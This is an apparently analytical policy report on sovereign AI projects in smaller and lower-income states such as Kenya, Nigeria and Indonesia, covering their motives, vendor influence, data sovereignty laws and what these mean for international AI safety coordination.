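# Sovereign AI in Smaller and Lower-Income States and Its Effect on Global Safety Coordination

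## What sovereign AI means and what safety coordination involves

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to choose, run and govern the artificial intelligence (AI) systems it relies on. Nvidia, the US chip designer, did much to popularize the term. Its head, Jensen Huang, told a Paris conference in November 2023 that every country needed sovereign AI, and a few months later the company launched a line of business around the idea (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, 2026). *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from 16 countries with a project in 2023. The list includes only projects that a government ties to national strategy and backs with substantial public money for domestic computing, models or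 data, following the working definition in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Ghana, Nepal, Cambodia and Papua New Guinea all joined the list in 2026. Two-fifths of the countries listed have a single project.

Over the same years, governments have begun to cooperate on AI safety. They negotiate common standards, test models together and, though less often so far, tell one another when an AI system has caused harm. Whether national AI projects make that cooperation easier or harder depends a good deal on what the states behind them actually control.

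### Sovereign AI and its relatives

Sovereign AI has no agreed definition. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), contrasts a harder sense, in which every component of a country's AI is domestic, with a softer one, in which the government keeps some leverage over what it buys abroad. Most countries could never afford the harder version. Under the softer one, a government may feel secure while its vendors can still change the terms. Stanford HAI defines sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and rearrange them when national priorities require it, which is close to how most governments use the term.

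Sovereign AI overlaps with three older terms. Digital sovereignty, the broadest, is a state's control over its information systems in general. Cloud sovereignty concerns where rented servers are located and who can access them. Data sovereignty is a state's legal and practical control over data that its people and institutions produce. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) draw roughly these distinctions in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*. A health ministry in Nairobi could keep its records on Kenyan servers under Kenyan law and still analyse them with a foreign model that it can neither inspect nor change. It would then have a fair degree of data sovereignty but very little sovereign AI.

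Data localisation is an even narrower concept, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that a foreign company can keep managing the data after the servers have moved.

### The AI stack and who controls it

An AI service needs energy, chips, data centres, data, models and applications. Analysts call these layers the AI stack, though they divide the stack differently. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) divides it into ten layers, including networks, governance and skilled people.

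Energy is the layer that states most often control, through national grids and utilities. For poorer states it is also an early obstacle. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 AI chips, modest by industry standards, draws up to 2.35 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads. In sub-Saharan Africa, where 600 million people have no electricity, such a cluster would compete with other needs for power.

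Chips are the tightest bottleneck. Nvidia's designs supply over 60 percent of the world's AI compute (the processing power used to train or run models), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Buyers depend on the supplier's government as well as the supplier. Meinhardt and colleagues note that US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

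The same index lists 5,427 data centres in the United States in 2025 and 529 in Germany, the second-highest total. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), which uses a different directory, counts about 260 in all of Africa. Such counts mix AI facilities with ordinary ones and ignore size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity in May 2025, measured by the performance of AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent. It also estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

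A data centre on national soil makes a country's computing sovereign by some definitions but not others. Stanford HAI observes that one government may call its computing sovereign because the data centre is inside its borders, another because a domestic firm owns it, and a third may look at the chip supplier's nationality. A country can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other two.

Data is easier to control by law, since a parliament can regulate what hospitals, banks and ministries do with their records. But people who are offline produce little digital data for training models. About 41 percent of Nigerians and 35 percent of Kenyans use the internet, according to World Bank figures that Cai and Guan cite. Governments also invest little in data. Only one in five of those that CNAS tracks backs a project with an explicit data component.

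Few countries lead at the model layer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Stanford HAI's index does not count frontier models, but it reports a related list, Epoch AI's hand-picked selection of "notable" models. In 2025 the United States produced 50 of these, China 30 and South Korea five; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The list favours large and much-cited systems. Even the wider tally of model releases in the index's policy chapter omits the small language models of sub-Saharan Africa, so model-building is somewhat more widespread than these counts show. Private investment is even more lopsided. Of the $344.7 billion that private investors put into AI worldwide in 2025, $285.9 billion went to the United States and $12.4 billion to China, according to the index figures that Cai and Guan reproduce.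 These sums exclude state spending, which matters a great deal in China and the Gulf.

Many developers keep their models on their own machines and sell access over the internet, but anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, run them on other hardware and modify them. CNAS finds that most national model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model. Cai and Guan warn that a free model still takes chips and engineers to run, that licences vary, and that most developers don't release their training data. Their claim that adopters cannot independently audit such models seems too strong, because anyone with the weights can test a model at length without the developer's permission, although the missing training data makes it hard to trace why the model behaves as it does.

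Applications, the products that citizens and officials use, are the least concentrated layer. Stanford HAI sees more room for countries to specialise here and points to financial applications in sub-Saharan Africa, where South Africa leads.

Almost no country could own the whole AI stack. Tanner and colleagues reach this conclusion and recommend "managed interdependence", which means diversifying suppliers and partners instead of replacing them. Their employers, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, take donations from Google, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies, whose interests this advice suits. Still, Cai and Guan, who write from Shanghai and have no such donors, also judge full autonomy across the stack extremely difficult in the near term.

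### Sovereignty as a matter of degree

Singh and Sengupta, two researchers at the consultancy Accenture writing in a personal capacity, offer a way to describe the positions in between. They divide sovereign AI into four pillars: data, compute, models and norms. By norms they mean the fit between a system and local languages, values and cultural priorities, and when they apply the scheme to India they count its planned AI safety institute under the same heading. Each pillar gets a score from 0 to 1, and a country's sovereignty S is the weighted sum

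S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

where D, C, M and N are the four scores and the weights, which add up to 1, express what the government cares about. Spending raises each score quickly at first and then by less and less.

The model score has an extra term, θDC, which multiplies the data score by the compute score. If θ is 0.5, a state with good data (0.8) and hardly any compute (0.1) gains only 0.04 from the term. If it raises compute to 0.5, the gain is 0.20. Data or compute alone therefore does little for a state's control over models. The framework also implies that where public money is scarce, a government should spend nothing on a pillar if the first unit of funding would achieve less there than elsewhere. For some poor states, that pillar may well be compute.

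Openness to foreign technology enters separately, on a scale from 0 (isolation) to 1. Its benefits flatten out as openness grows, while the cost of exposure rises in a straight line, so the best level is the point where one more step adds as much risk as benefit:

O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight a government puts on sovereignty, g and k set the size of the benefits, p is the cost of exposure and λ is the government's sensitivity to risk. Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete isolation and complete openness are rarely the best choice, but the algebra alone does not show this. If λp is at least as large as (1 − α)gk, the formula puts the best level at zero, and they do not estimate these values for any country. The model does show what a government would have to believe to prefer isolation.

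India's profile is uneven. In November 2025, Singh and Sengupta judged that India had footholds in data and compute and some momentum in norms, but was weak in models because it had not yet released its own foundation model. That changed by February 2026, when developers showcased the Sarvam and Param2 models at a summit in Delhi. The hardware has changed much less. India buys its AI processors from Nvidia and AMD and relies heavily on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud services, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which calls such arrangements "partial sovereignty".

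Having more suppliers does not always give a state more control. Malaysia hosts data centres of both Amazon Web Services and China's Alibaba, which gives it an alternative if one relationship deteriorates. But according to Tech Policy Press, the same policy exposes infrastructure on Malaysian soil to both American and Chinese law.

### Which states are in question

India has a market and a bargaining position that Kenya and Kazakhstan lack. Cai and Guan sort the countries of the Global South into four types, based on each state's capacity (infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulators) and what it wants from AI governance.

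| Type | Capability and aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium; AI for farming, health, schools and public services | Kenya |
| Rule-balancing | Medium; flexible regional rules that leave room between the great powers | Indonesia |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium to high; its own rules and its own infrastructure | India |
| External-embedding | Weak; rule templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Pacific island states |

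Most of the African Union, including Nigeria, falls into the development-first group. Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates join India among the sovereignty-shapers. They serve best as comparisons because they can buy or negotiate for things the other states cannot. This report groups Kazakhstan, an upper-middle-income state with a national model and a supercomputer built on foreign chips, with the smaller states.

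Cai and Guan work at Fudan University, a Chinese state university, and published the typology for the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Those ties are a reason to discount their sympathetic account of Chinese initiatives, but their sorting of countries depends less on that sympathy. The sorting still involves judgement, since they infer a state's aims from its strategies, budgets and partnerships, and they accept that a country can fit two types or move between them. Papua New Guinea, for example, is in the region they associate with borrowed rules, yet it has launched the first sovereign AI project that CNAS has recorded in the Pacific.

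### Three channels of safety coordination

Companies train models in one country and sell them in many others, and once a model's weights are published, no one can recall the copies. A flaw in the original can turn up wherever people use the model or build on it, including in a national model with a local name. Governments have three main ways to deal with this together.

Common standards are agreed specifications for how developers should build, test or document an AI system. Technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the engineers' association IEEE and the UN's International Telecommunication Union do most of the drafting, as Cai and Guan describe. Newer organisations such as WAICO, which opened in Shanghai in July 2026, are competing for a role. A small country has little power to make foreign developers follow a national specification, but it can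 ask them to meet one that larger markets already require. Tanner and colleagues fear that national systems will instead develop without coordination and be unable to work with one another.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, including whether its safeguards hold. Governments share evaluations through their AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI. These institutes exchange methods and results or run tests jointly, as some do through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The work crosses borders because the developer's home government may be able to examine a model before release, while the states that import it know best the languages and public services it will be used in.

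An AI incident is an event in which developing or using an AI system causes harm or infringes rights. Incident reporting means recording such events in a form that lets regulators and developers elsewhere recognise and correct the same fault. For example, if a model causes harm in Jakarta and only a company in California can repair it, the report needs to reach that company.

States exposed to the same AI risks can still have different priorities. Cai and Guan argue that for many Global South governments, crop warnings, public health and digital identity are more pressing than the catastrophic risks of frontier models, and that rules written only for those risks will not meet these governments' needs. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, suggests that these priorities could shift as powerful models spread. If an AI-enabled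 attack from abroad shut down a country's power grid, that country's government would have its own reasons to join shared safety work.

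## Why lower-income countries want their own AI

Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia could rent foreign models far stronger than any they are likely to build, but their governments have several reasons to build their own. Each reason rests on a causal claim, and some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

Governments set out these reasons mainly in national AI strategies, which they write partly to attract investors and donors, and often with help from both. Germany, Canada, Britain and the EU supported the work behind the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). The final version of Nigeria's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from the state's centre for AI and robotics (NCAIR), lists 151 contributors, more than 20 of whom work for Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Huawei.

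### Dependence and value taken abroad

A country that runs its hospitals or tax office on a foreign AI system can lose access if the supplier, or the supplier's government, decides to withdraw it. A domestic system would give the country a backup. Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, who heads Nigeria's information technology agency, told a summit in Abuja that heavy reliance on foreign-controlled AI could undermine the country's digital and economic sovereignty, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *NITDA cautions Nigeria against relying on foreign AI systems* (2026). Gordon (2026) writes in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that smaller economies mainly fear being cut off, while the main concern is personal data in Europe and local industry in the Middle East and much of Asia.

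Countries that rely on foreign AI can lose access to it, as the US government showed in June 2026 when it blocked access to an Anthropic model. There is less evidence that building their own AI would protect them. A model already running on chips inside the country would keep working after a cut-off for as long as the hardware lasted, but replacing or expanding that hardware would still require imports. Domestic AI work can also depend on foreign money. Foreign governments and multinational companies provide most of Kenya's AI research funding, according to *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026). The Government of Kenya acknowledges that this reliance may limit the autonomy of local projects.

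One complaint is that foreign companies extract data and cheap labour from poorer countries to build models, then sell the models back to them. Kenya's government reports widespread concern about "data colonialism". People it interviewed also said that many Kenyans who work in AI are stuck in entry-level jobs such as labelling the examples that models learn from (data annotation).

Pay figures support the labour half of this complaint. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) cites hourly rates at Scale AI, a US annotation company, of $21.55 for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language. Part of that gap probably reflects ordinary wage differences between Germany and India. The value of the data is much harder to establish.

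Even if the complaint is right, building a national model is an indirect way to address it, since much of the budget would go to foreign chip suppliers. A Nigerian bill takes a more direct approach that doesn't require the state to train a model. According to *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill would make foreign digital companies that earn money from Nigerian users contribute to the economy and pay for the use of Nigerian data.

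### Local languages

Developers train most leading models largely on English and Mandarin text, so the models may work poorly for speakers of other languages. Governments conclude that models built at home would do better. The draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* from Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy describes locally developed AI as far better equipped for Nigerian problems than models made for other people and places. The minister has since promoted a state-backed model for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and English, according to the news site Techeconomy. In Indonesia, public and private partners developed Sahabat-AI, a family of open models for the country's own languages, with Nvidia's involvement.

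These languages have many speakers but far less digital text than English. Indonesian, for example, has more than 200 million speakers, as Gordon notes.

Many people believe, plausibly, that foreign models do worse in local languages, but policy papers seldom measure the difference. Meinhardt and colleagues say these models often underperform but give no test results. Yew and colleagues point to SEA-LION, a model family from Singapore's government that, according to press coverage in 2025, beat leading corporate models on Indonesian languages. Foreign developers have released several generations of models since then and may have narrowed the gap. The example also supports sharing models between countries rather than building one for each, because Singapore built SEA-LION and Indonesians can use it. Better Indonesian training text would improve any developer's model. The case for public money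 is strongest for languages that no company expects to profit from.

Concerns about language are also partly political. South Korea's push for its own models grew stronger after OpenAI's GPT-4 described ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed with Japan, contrary to Seoul's position. Chatham House, a London think tank, says non-democratic governments worry about what foreign models tell their citizens. A model that "reflects national values" could be one that explains crop disease in a farmer's own dialect or one that avoids criticizing the president, and the strategies' wording allows both.

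### Jobs and domestic industry

Kenya's government wants the country to become a net exporter of AI technology and services. Nigeria's 2024 draft AI strategy cites forecasts by the consultancies PwC and McKinsey that AI could add $15.7 trillion and $13 trillion, respectively, to the world economy by 2030. The draft acknowledges that PwC expects smaller gains in developing countries, where fewer firms will adopt the technology.

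These forecasts only weakly support the case for sovereign AI. Most of the early gains PwC predicts would come from higher productivity, which a clinic or a bank can achieve with a model built in any country. The forecasts are a better argument for expanding electricity, internet access and training. A better argument for domestic production is that it would give local people skilled work. If nobody in Nairobi builds AI systems, an annotator there has few senior jobs to move into, and the Government of Kenya fears that its best engineers will leave. It also reports a severe shortage of the advanced specialists that an export industry would need.

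Nigeria has received some investment since it began its strategy. NCAIR (2026), a review of the strategy's first two years, lists a 100-megawatt AI data centre campus by Kasi Cloud in Lekki and a $235 million data centre by the telecoms company MTN. Neither shows that the strategy caused the investment, since a country of Nigeria's size would attract data centres anyway. AI also threatens jobs, and the Kenyan government lists job losses first among its citizens' concerns.

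### Security and exposure to foreign law

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data even when they store it abroad. Chinese law requires companies that store data in China to give the state access. Chatham House finds that such laws increasingly push governments towards domestic computing and open-source models, even in close US allies such as Canada. Kenya's government warns that the country's heavy reliance on foreign data centres could expose it to outside manipulation, privacy breaches and threats to national security.

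This motive has the firmest legal basis, because the statute gives the US government the power to demand the data. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to compensate European customers if they disclose data in breach of EU law. Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an implicit admission that the companies' technical safeguards leave the data under American jurisdiction. The strategies cite no cases of the United States using this power against an African or Southeast Asian government.

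Data localisation doesn't remove this exposure if an American company still runs the servers, and it may add new risks. Kenya's strategy describes the country's electricity and networks as unreliable and its cybersecurity rules as still evolving, so a ministry that moved from a large foreign cloud to a weak local one could gain legal protection but become more vulnerable to hackers.

### National standing

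Several governments want to lead their region in AI. Kenya plans to become Africa's leading hub for AI models. Nigeria's 2024 draft describes a chance to lead Africa in AI, and Rwanda's policy aims to make the country a "leading African Innovation Hub". Vietnam's 2021 strategy sets a target that is easier to check, which is to be among the top four countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) for AI research and applications by 2030.

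The claim is that a reputation for AI brings investment, talent and influence. *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, a paper from CIPIT at Strathmore University in Nairobi, connects the export goal with Kenya's regional and global position. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have committed $1 billion to Kenya, but the planned data centre has not yet been built, and Kenya's geothermal power may have mattered as much as its reputation. Rankings give the African claims little support. Nigeria's own draft strategy reports that the country came 61st of 62 in one global AI index and 103rd of 193 in another.

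Small states can also gain standing by working together. Singapore and Rwanda produced an *AI Playbook for Small States* for a forum of 108 countries and presented it at the United Nations in 2024. Yew and colleagues see the playbook as an example of sovereignty based on recognition by other states and on pooled demand and talent. This form of sovereignty costs far less than a supercomputer and fits most easily with international safety work.

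### How the strategies rank these motives

The two African national strategies list growth first, while Indonesia's gives more prominence to independence from foreign suppliers. The differences between the documents are fairly consistent, although the order of a list is weak evidence of what a government cares about most. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, gives the goals of Nigeria's final strategy. The rows on Indonesia and Vietnam follow Chatham House.

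| Strategy | What comes first | Where dependence comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2025 | Economic growth, then public-sector efficiency and competitiveness | Protection from foreign-built AI is fourth of five reasons for a strategy |
| Nigeria, 2024 draft and 2025 final | Growth and competitiveness, then social development and inclusion | The draft mentions "rebalancing power structures" as a benefit of local AI |
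| Indonesia | Public services, which account for all five priority areas | An explicit aim to avoid foreign dependence |
| Vietnam, 2021 | Industry and regional rank | Not a leading theme |
| African Union, continental strategy | Digital transformation under common rules | Sovereign computing appears in a separate 2025 declaration |

The African Union's strategy differs in kind from the others. According to the Government of Kenya's summary, it recommends industry codes of conduct, technical standards, certification bodies, testing of AI systems before use and national AI councils, and gives states without AI rules a template they can adopt. That summary comes from a chapter on law and regulation, so it probably understates the economic side. Still, a continental body has no hospital to run or industry to protect, and it can usefully offer consistency between its members. Yew and colleagues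 note that African states included sovereign computing infrastructure among their commitments in the 2025 Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence.

The public may rank its priorities in yet another order. Kenya's government lists control over data third among its citizens' worries, behind job losses and unequal access to technology. Public demand for sovereign AI may therefore be weaker than official demand, or people may express it as demands for work and connectivity.

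### Where shared risks come in the ranking

None of these motives concerns the main dangers discussed at most international safety meetings. In June 2026 Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, held a workshop on sovereignty and risk. The resulting memo from Stanford FSI concludes that cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents "have not been central" to sovereignty debates in emerging economies and middle powers. Governments there tend to see these dangers as remote, or as less pressing than growth, political independence and access to AI. The AI risks they recognise most readily are job losses in the informal economy and falling pay for their workers in global supply chains.

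The workshop brought together people from companies, universities and civil society, and the memo focuses mainly on American strategy, so it is informed opinion, not a survey of governments. Kenya's strategy largely supports the memo's view, since its list of eight public concerns doesn't include catastrophic risk. But African policy does address safety. The same strategy warns of automated cyberattacks and plans for risk and safety frameworks, and some interviewees wanted a definition of AI safety suited to the Global South. Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration, the 2023 statement in which governments agreed to cooperate on AI risks.

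A finance ministry could reasonably rank the risks this way. In setting its budget, it has to consider how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how much its own spending would change it. If AI displaces clerks and market traders, the ministry loses tax revenue and faces demands for support, which participants in Kenya's town hall meetings have already made. It can do something about both problems. A loss of control over a frontier model might be far worse, but a few companies and their home governments make most of the decisions that would prevent it. Kenya would pay the full cost of any contribution to prevention and receive only a small share of the benefit, which would go to the whole world.

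A health ministry can refuse to buy a diagnostic tool that would harm patients this year by misreading notes in Kiswahili. But it has no authority over the safeguards that might stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen, even though it would have to treat the people who got sick.

This reasoning justifies spending little on shared risks, but it is a poor reason to ignore them, since sending an official to a joint exercise or passing on a report of a failure costs very little.

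### Who sells sovereign AI

Governments had help in arriving at the idea of sovereign AI, including from Nvidia. The company reportedly earns about $30 billion a year from sovereign AI, or 14 percent of its revenue, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, who found Nvidia-supported "AI factories" in 25 countries by June 2026. An AI factory is a data centre supplied as a complete design, including chips, networking and software. Nvidia says some can be running within 90 days. The buyer or operator is often a national telecoms company, such as Telconet in Ecuador. Nvidia has a commercial reason to seek these customers because its biggest buyers, American cloud companies, are developing their own chips.

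Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell "sovereign" versions of their cloud services, with different degrees of separation from the company. In some versions, the company still runs the servers but adds controls, such as letting the customer hold the encryption keys. In others, it licenses its technology to a local operator. It may also install a system with no connection to its global network, mainly for defence and intelligence agencies. OpenAI sells access to its models and says it is not offering countries models of their own. Its OpenAI for Countries programme had 18 national projects by June 2026, some of which adapt ChatGPT for schools and public offices.

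ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, calls sovereign AI a "sales channel". It argues that the loudest advocate of sovereign AI is Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips nearly every project has to buy at taxpayers' expense. In February 2024, Huang told the Emirati AI minister that putting a nation's language and culture into a model was "not that costly".

Yew and colleagues argue from history, comparing Nvidia and the cloud companies with the American and British firms that ran Middle Eastern oil in the twentieth century. Aramco, then American-owned, hired historians and political scientists to present its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership in building a modern nation. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company answered disputes over profits with complex royalty formulas, which kept the argument on technical details and left the company in control.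 Producing countries later nationalised their oil but still depended on foreign experts, because the companies had trained local staff mostly to operate particular machines.

The last of these parallels is the most useful for a government about to sign a contract. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and its guide to building sovereign models relies throughout on NeMo, its own software toolkit. NeMo is free to download, but using it in production requires a licence, which starts at $4,500 per chip per year. Engineers who learn only these tools will find it hard to switch suppliers. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much transferable skill a project leaves behind, much as Aramco began to score its suppliers on local training, research and wages after it became Saudi-owned.

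The comparison has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Oil companies paid for a resource that existed only in certain places, while AI companies claim to be bringing the resource with them. A country also keeps the data it shares, whereas it can sell a barrel of oil only once. The paper's account of Nvidia relies heavily on the company's blog, which is good evidence of how Nvidia sells but not of what its customers end up with.

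The need for sovereign AI could be real even if vendors promote it only to sell their products, just as drug companies advertise treatments for real diseases. Meinhardt and colleagues sharply criticise the dependence these products create, but they also find that many of the projects keep public records in the country and give local developers their first access to advanced chips. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all funded their institute, so their favourable findings warrant some caution.

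The dates offer more independent support for the view that governments and communities wanted control and a domestic industry before vendors began promoting sovereign AI. Indigenous nations in Canada were asserting rights over their own data in 1998. Mauritius published an AI strategy in 2018 and Vietnam in 2021, well before Huang's speeches of 2023 and 2024. Vendors later named this goal and sold products to meet it. They probably have more influence on what governments buy than on whether they want their own AI. Nvidia stands to gain much more from a ministry that orders an AI factory than from one that pays people to record and transcribe Hausa, even where the recordings would help patients more.

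## Data sovereignty laws and what they control

A government that can't afford many chips can still pass laws about data, as Ghana did in 2012, Kenya in 2019 and Nigeria in 2023. These laws set rules for anyone who holds or transfers data about the country's people. They have much less effect on foreign companies and governments that can already access the data.

### The legal tools

Section 50 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (Kenya Law, 2019) lets a cabinet secretary require certain kinds of processing to be done on servers in Kenya, to protect state revenue or strategic interests. *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (Kenya Law, 2022) apply this localisation duty to civil registration, elections, public finance, basic education, protected computer systems, and primary and secondary health care. But they let an organisation use servers abroad if it keeps "at least one serving copy"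 of the data in Kenya. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Cross Border Data Transfer* (2026) gives the example of a Kenyan hospital with patient records on foreign servers, which meets the duty if it maintains an accurate, up-to-date copy in Kenya. That copy lets Kenya read its own records if the foreign provider fails or withdraws, but it doesn't stop the provider from reading them.

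Separate rules cover data that leaves Kenya. A Kenyan organisation may send personal data abroad if it proves to the Commissioner that suitable safeguards exist, or if the transfer is necessary, for instance to perform a contract or serve the public interest. It can also rely on the person's consent or on an adequacy decision, the Commissioner's finding that the destination protects data well enough. For sensitive data, including health data, the Act requires both consent and confirmed safeguards. The Commissioner can suspend or ban a transfer, and treats processing personal data on a foreign cloud server as a transfer. Contracts must also stop the recipient from passing data on for its own purposes, such as product improvement. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner admits that enforcement against organisations abroad is difficult and that cooperation between national regulators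 is often slow, so in practice the hospital that sends the data is much easier to punish than the company that receives it.

Governments also classify their data so that officials know what they may publish, share or put on a commercial cloud. Kenya's 2023 *Digital Health Act* (Kenya Law) sorts health data into six classes, including identifiable patient records, records without names, and aggregate statistics. It makes the state's Digital Health Agency the custodian of all health data. The law's main limits on disclosure cover only sensitive personal data. They do not apply to records that no longer identify anyone, which have their own class, although a developer could still train a model on them. Classification mainly binds officials and health workers, and the penalties fall on individuals. Anyone who shares sensitive health data with an unauthorised party risks up to ten years in prison,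 according to the statutes reprinted in Transform Health Kenya's *Kenya's Digital Health Act & Data Protection Act* (2026).

These laws protect personal data but give little protection to language collections. Kenya's Data Protection Act defines personal data as information about an identifiable person, so it covers a recording of a named farmer but not a collection of folk tales in Kikuyu. Communities and broadcasters that own such collections rely on licences instead. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shares its speech data under its own licence, which is meant to return any benefits to Māori. Researchers at the University of Pretoria helped draft the Nwulite Obodo licence, which gives users in developing countries easier terms than users in rich ones. A licence binds those who accept it, and the owner usually has to enforce it in court. It offers little help with text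 that a developer has already copied from the open web.

### Where the server is and who controls it

Under the US CLOUD Act, US authorities can order an American company to hand over data stored in Nairobi just as they can for data stored in Virginia. Richer countries have the same problem. According to Chatham House, the Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that another jurisdiction could claim legal control over data stored in Canada.

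Encryption can limit a cloud provider's access to its customers' data. Meinhardt and colleagues report that customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep the encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and revoke access at any time, which makes their stored data unreadable to the company. But for a language model to summarise a note, the machine running the model has to decrypt the text. Some chips can shield the text even then, a technique known as confidential computing, though the customer has to trust the chip's design and the provider's set-up.

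Customers who hold their own encryption keys can still lose access if a provider shuts down its service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court to contest any order to suspend their services, but that promise covers only Europe. Control also depends on the type of service. Most AI chat services are finished software, and Kenya's regulator warns that customers who rent finished software have less control over personal data than those who rent computing power and run their own systems on it.

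### A health ministry's patient notes

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants a model to summarise clinic notes and flag dangerous drug combinations. It could use an American company's service hosted overseas, use that company's service hosted in its Nairobi data centre, or run an open-weight model on the ministry's own machines.

| Set-up | Who can read the notes | Who can keep them | Who can cut off what |
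|---|---|---|---|
| Service overseas | The ministry, the company and, with a legal order, US authorities | The company, for as long as its contract allows | The company or the US government can end the service; the ministry still has its own copy of the records |
| Same company's data centre in Nairobi | The same parties, unless the ministry holds the keys and the chips shield the text | The company, on Kenyan soil | The company or the US government can still end the service |
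| Open-weight model on the ministry's machines | Ministry staff and any intruder | The ministry | Nobody abroad can recall the model; suppliers can refuse new chips |

Each note sent to the overseas service is encrypted in transit, but the company's servers decrypt it before the model processes it. The ministry would need patients' consent, confirmed safeguards and a copy of the records in Kenya. If the company trained a new model on the notes without instructions to do so, the Act would treat it as a data controller, with all of a controller's legal duties, but the ministry might never find out about the training.

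The move to Nairobi would fully satisfy the data localisation requirement. It would change little else, because the same staff would run the same software under the same American law. The ministry might get faster responses, and Kenyan investigators could access the machines.

The open-weight model brings the largest gain, since it keeps working if the developer or its government withdraws support. In *You cannot download a data centre* (2026), Reda Sadki of the Geneva Learning Foundation argues that developing countries probably cannot control hardware but may be able to control models. He defines sovereignty as the ability to choose, to leave and to judge. Judging may be the hardest for a ministry. The developer of a downloaded model sees none of the notes or answers, so if the model keeps misreading a Kiswahili abbreviation, only the ministry's own staff can notice. They would also have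 to install any fix and protect the machines from hackers.

### How far the laws are enforced

Kenya's data protection regulator has handled over 9,000 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, according to *Health Data Protection in Kenya* (2026) by the international law firm Clyde & Co, which sees a clear shift from advice to penalties. Fines remain small because the Data Protection Act caps each one at five million shillings (roughly $40,000) or one percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. That might deter a clinic but not a cloud company. The power to suspend data transfers is a more serious threat. If an organisation ignores a breach abroad and obstructs the investigation, the government can also order it to move the data back to Kenya.

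Nigeria's detailed transfer rules took effect only on 19 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria*. They allow transfers to countries that the Nigeria Data Protection Commission considers adequate. Legal summaries differ on what transfers to other countries require. IAPP's *From principles to practice* describes an approved legal instrument plus the Commission's authorisation, while Mondaq's *Highlights of the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive* lists the person's consent as mandatory. A careful hospital in Lagos would get the instrument, the authorisation and the consent, which makes a routine transfer slow. Many countries have modelled their data laws on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports critics' concern that poorer countries may lack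 the capacity to enforce rules designed for Europe.

The hardest test of data sovereignty laws so far has come from the United States government. Since December 2025 it has offered African countries new health aid agreements, many of which require access to health data. At least nine countries have agreed to send data and biological specimens within five days of a request. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* (Zimba, 2026) reports that the United States may then pass them to up to ten unnamed American organisations to develop diagnostics and treatments. *Digital Colonialism* (Lerner and Barry-Jester, 2026) found that Uganda gave the United States direct access to nine health data systems for seven years, in a deal that brings $1.7 billion in aid over five years.

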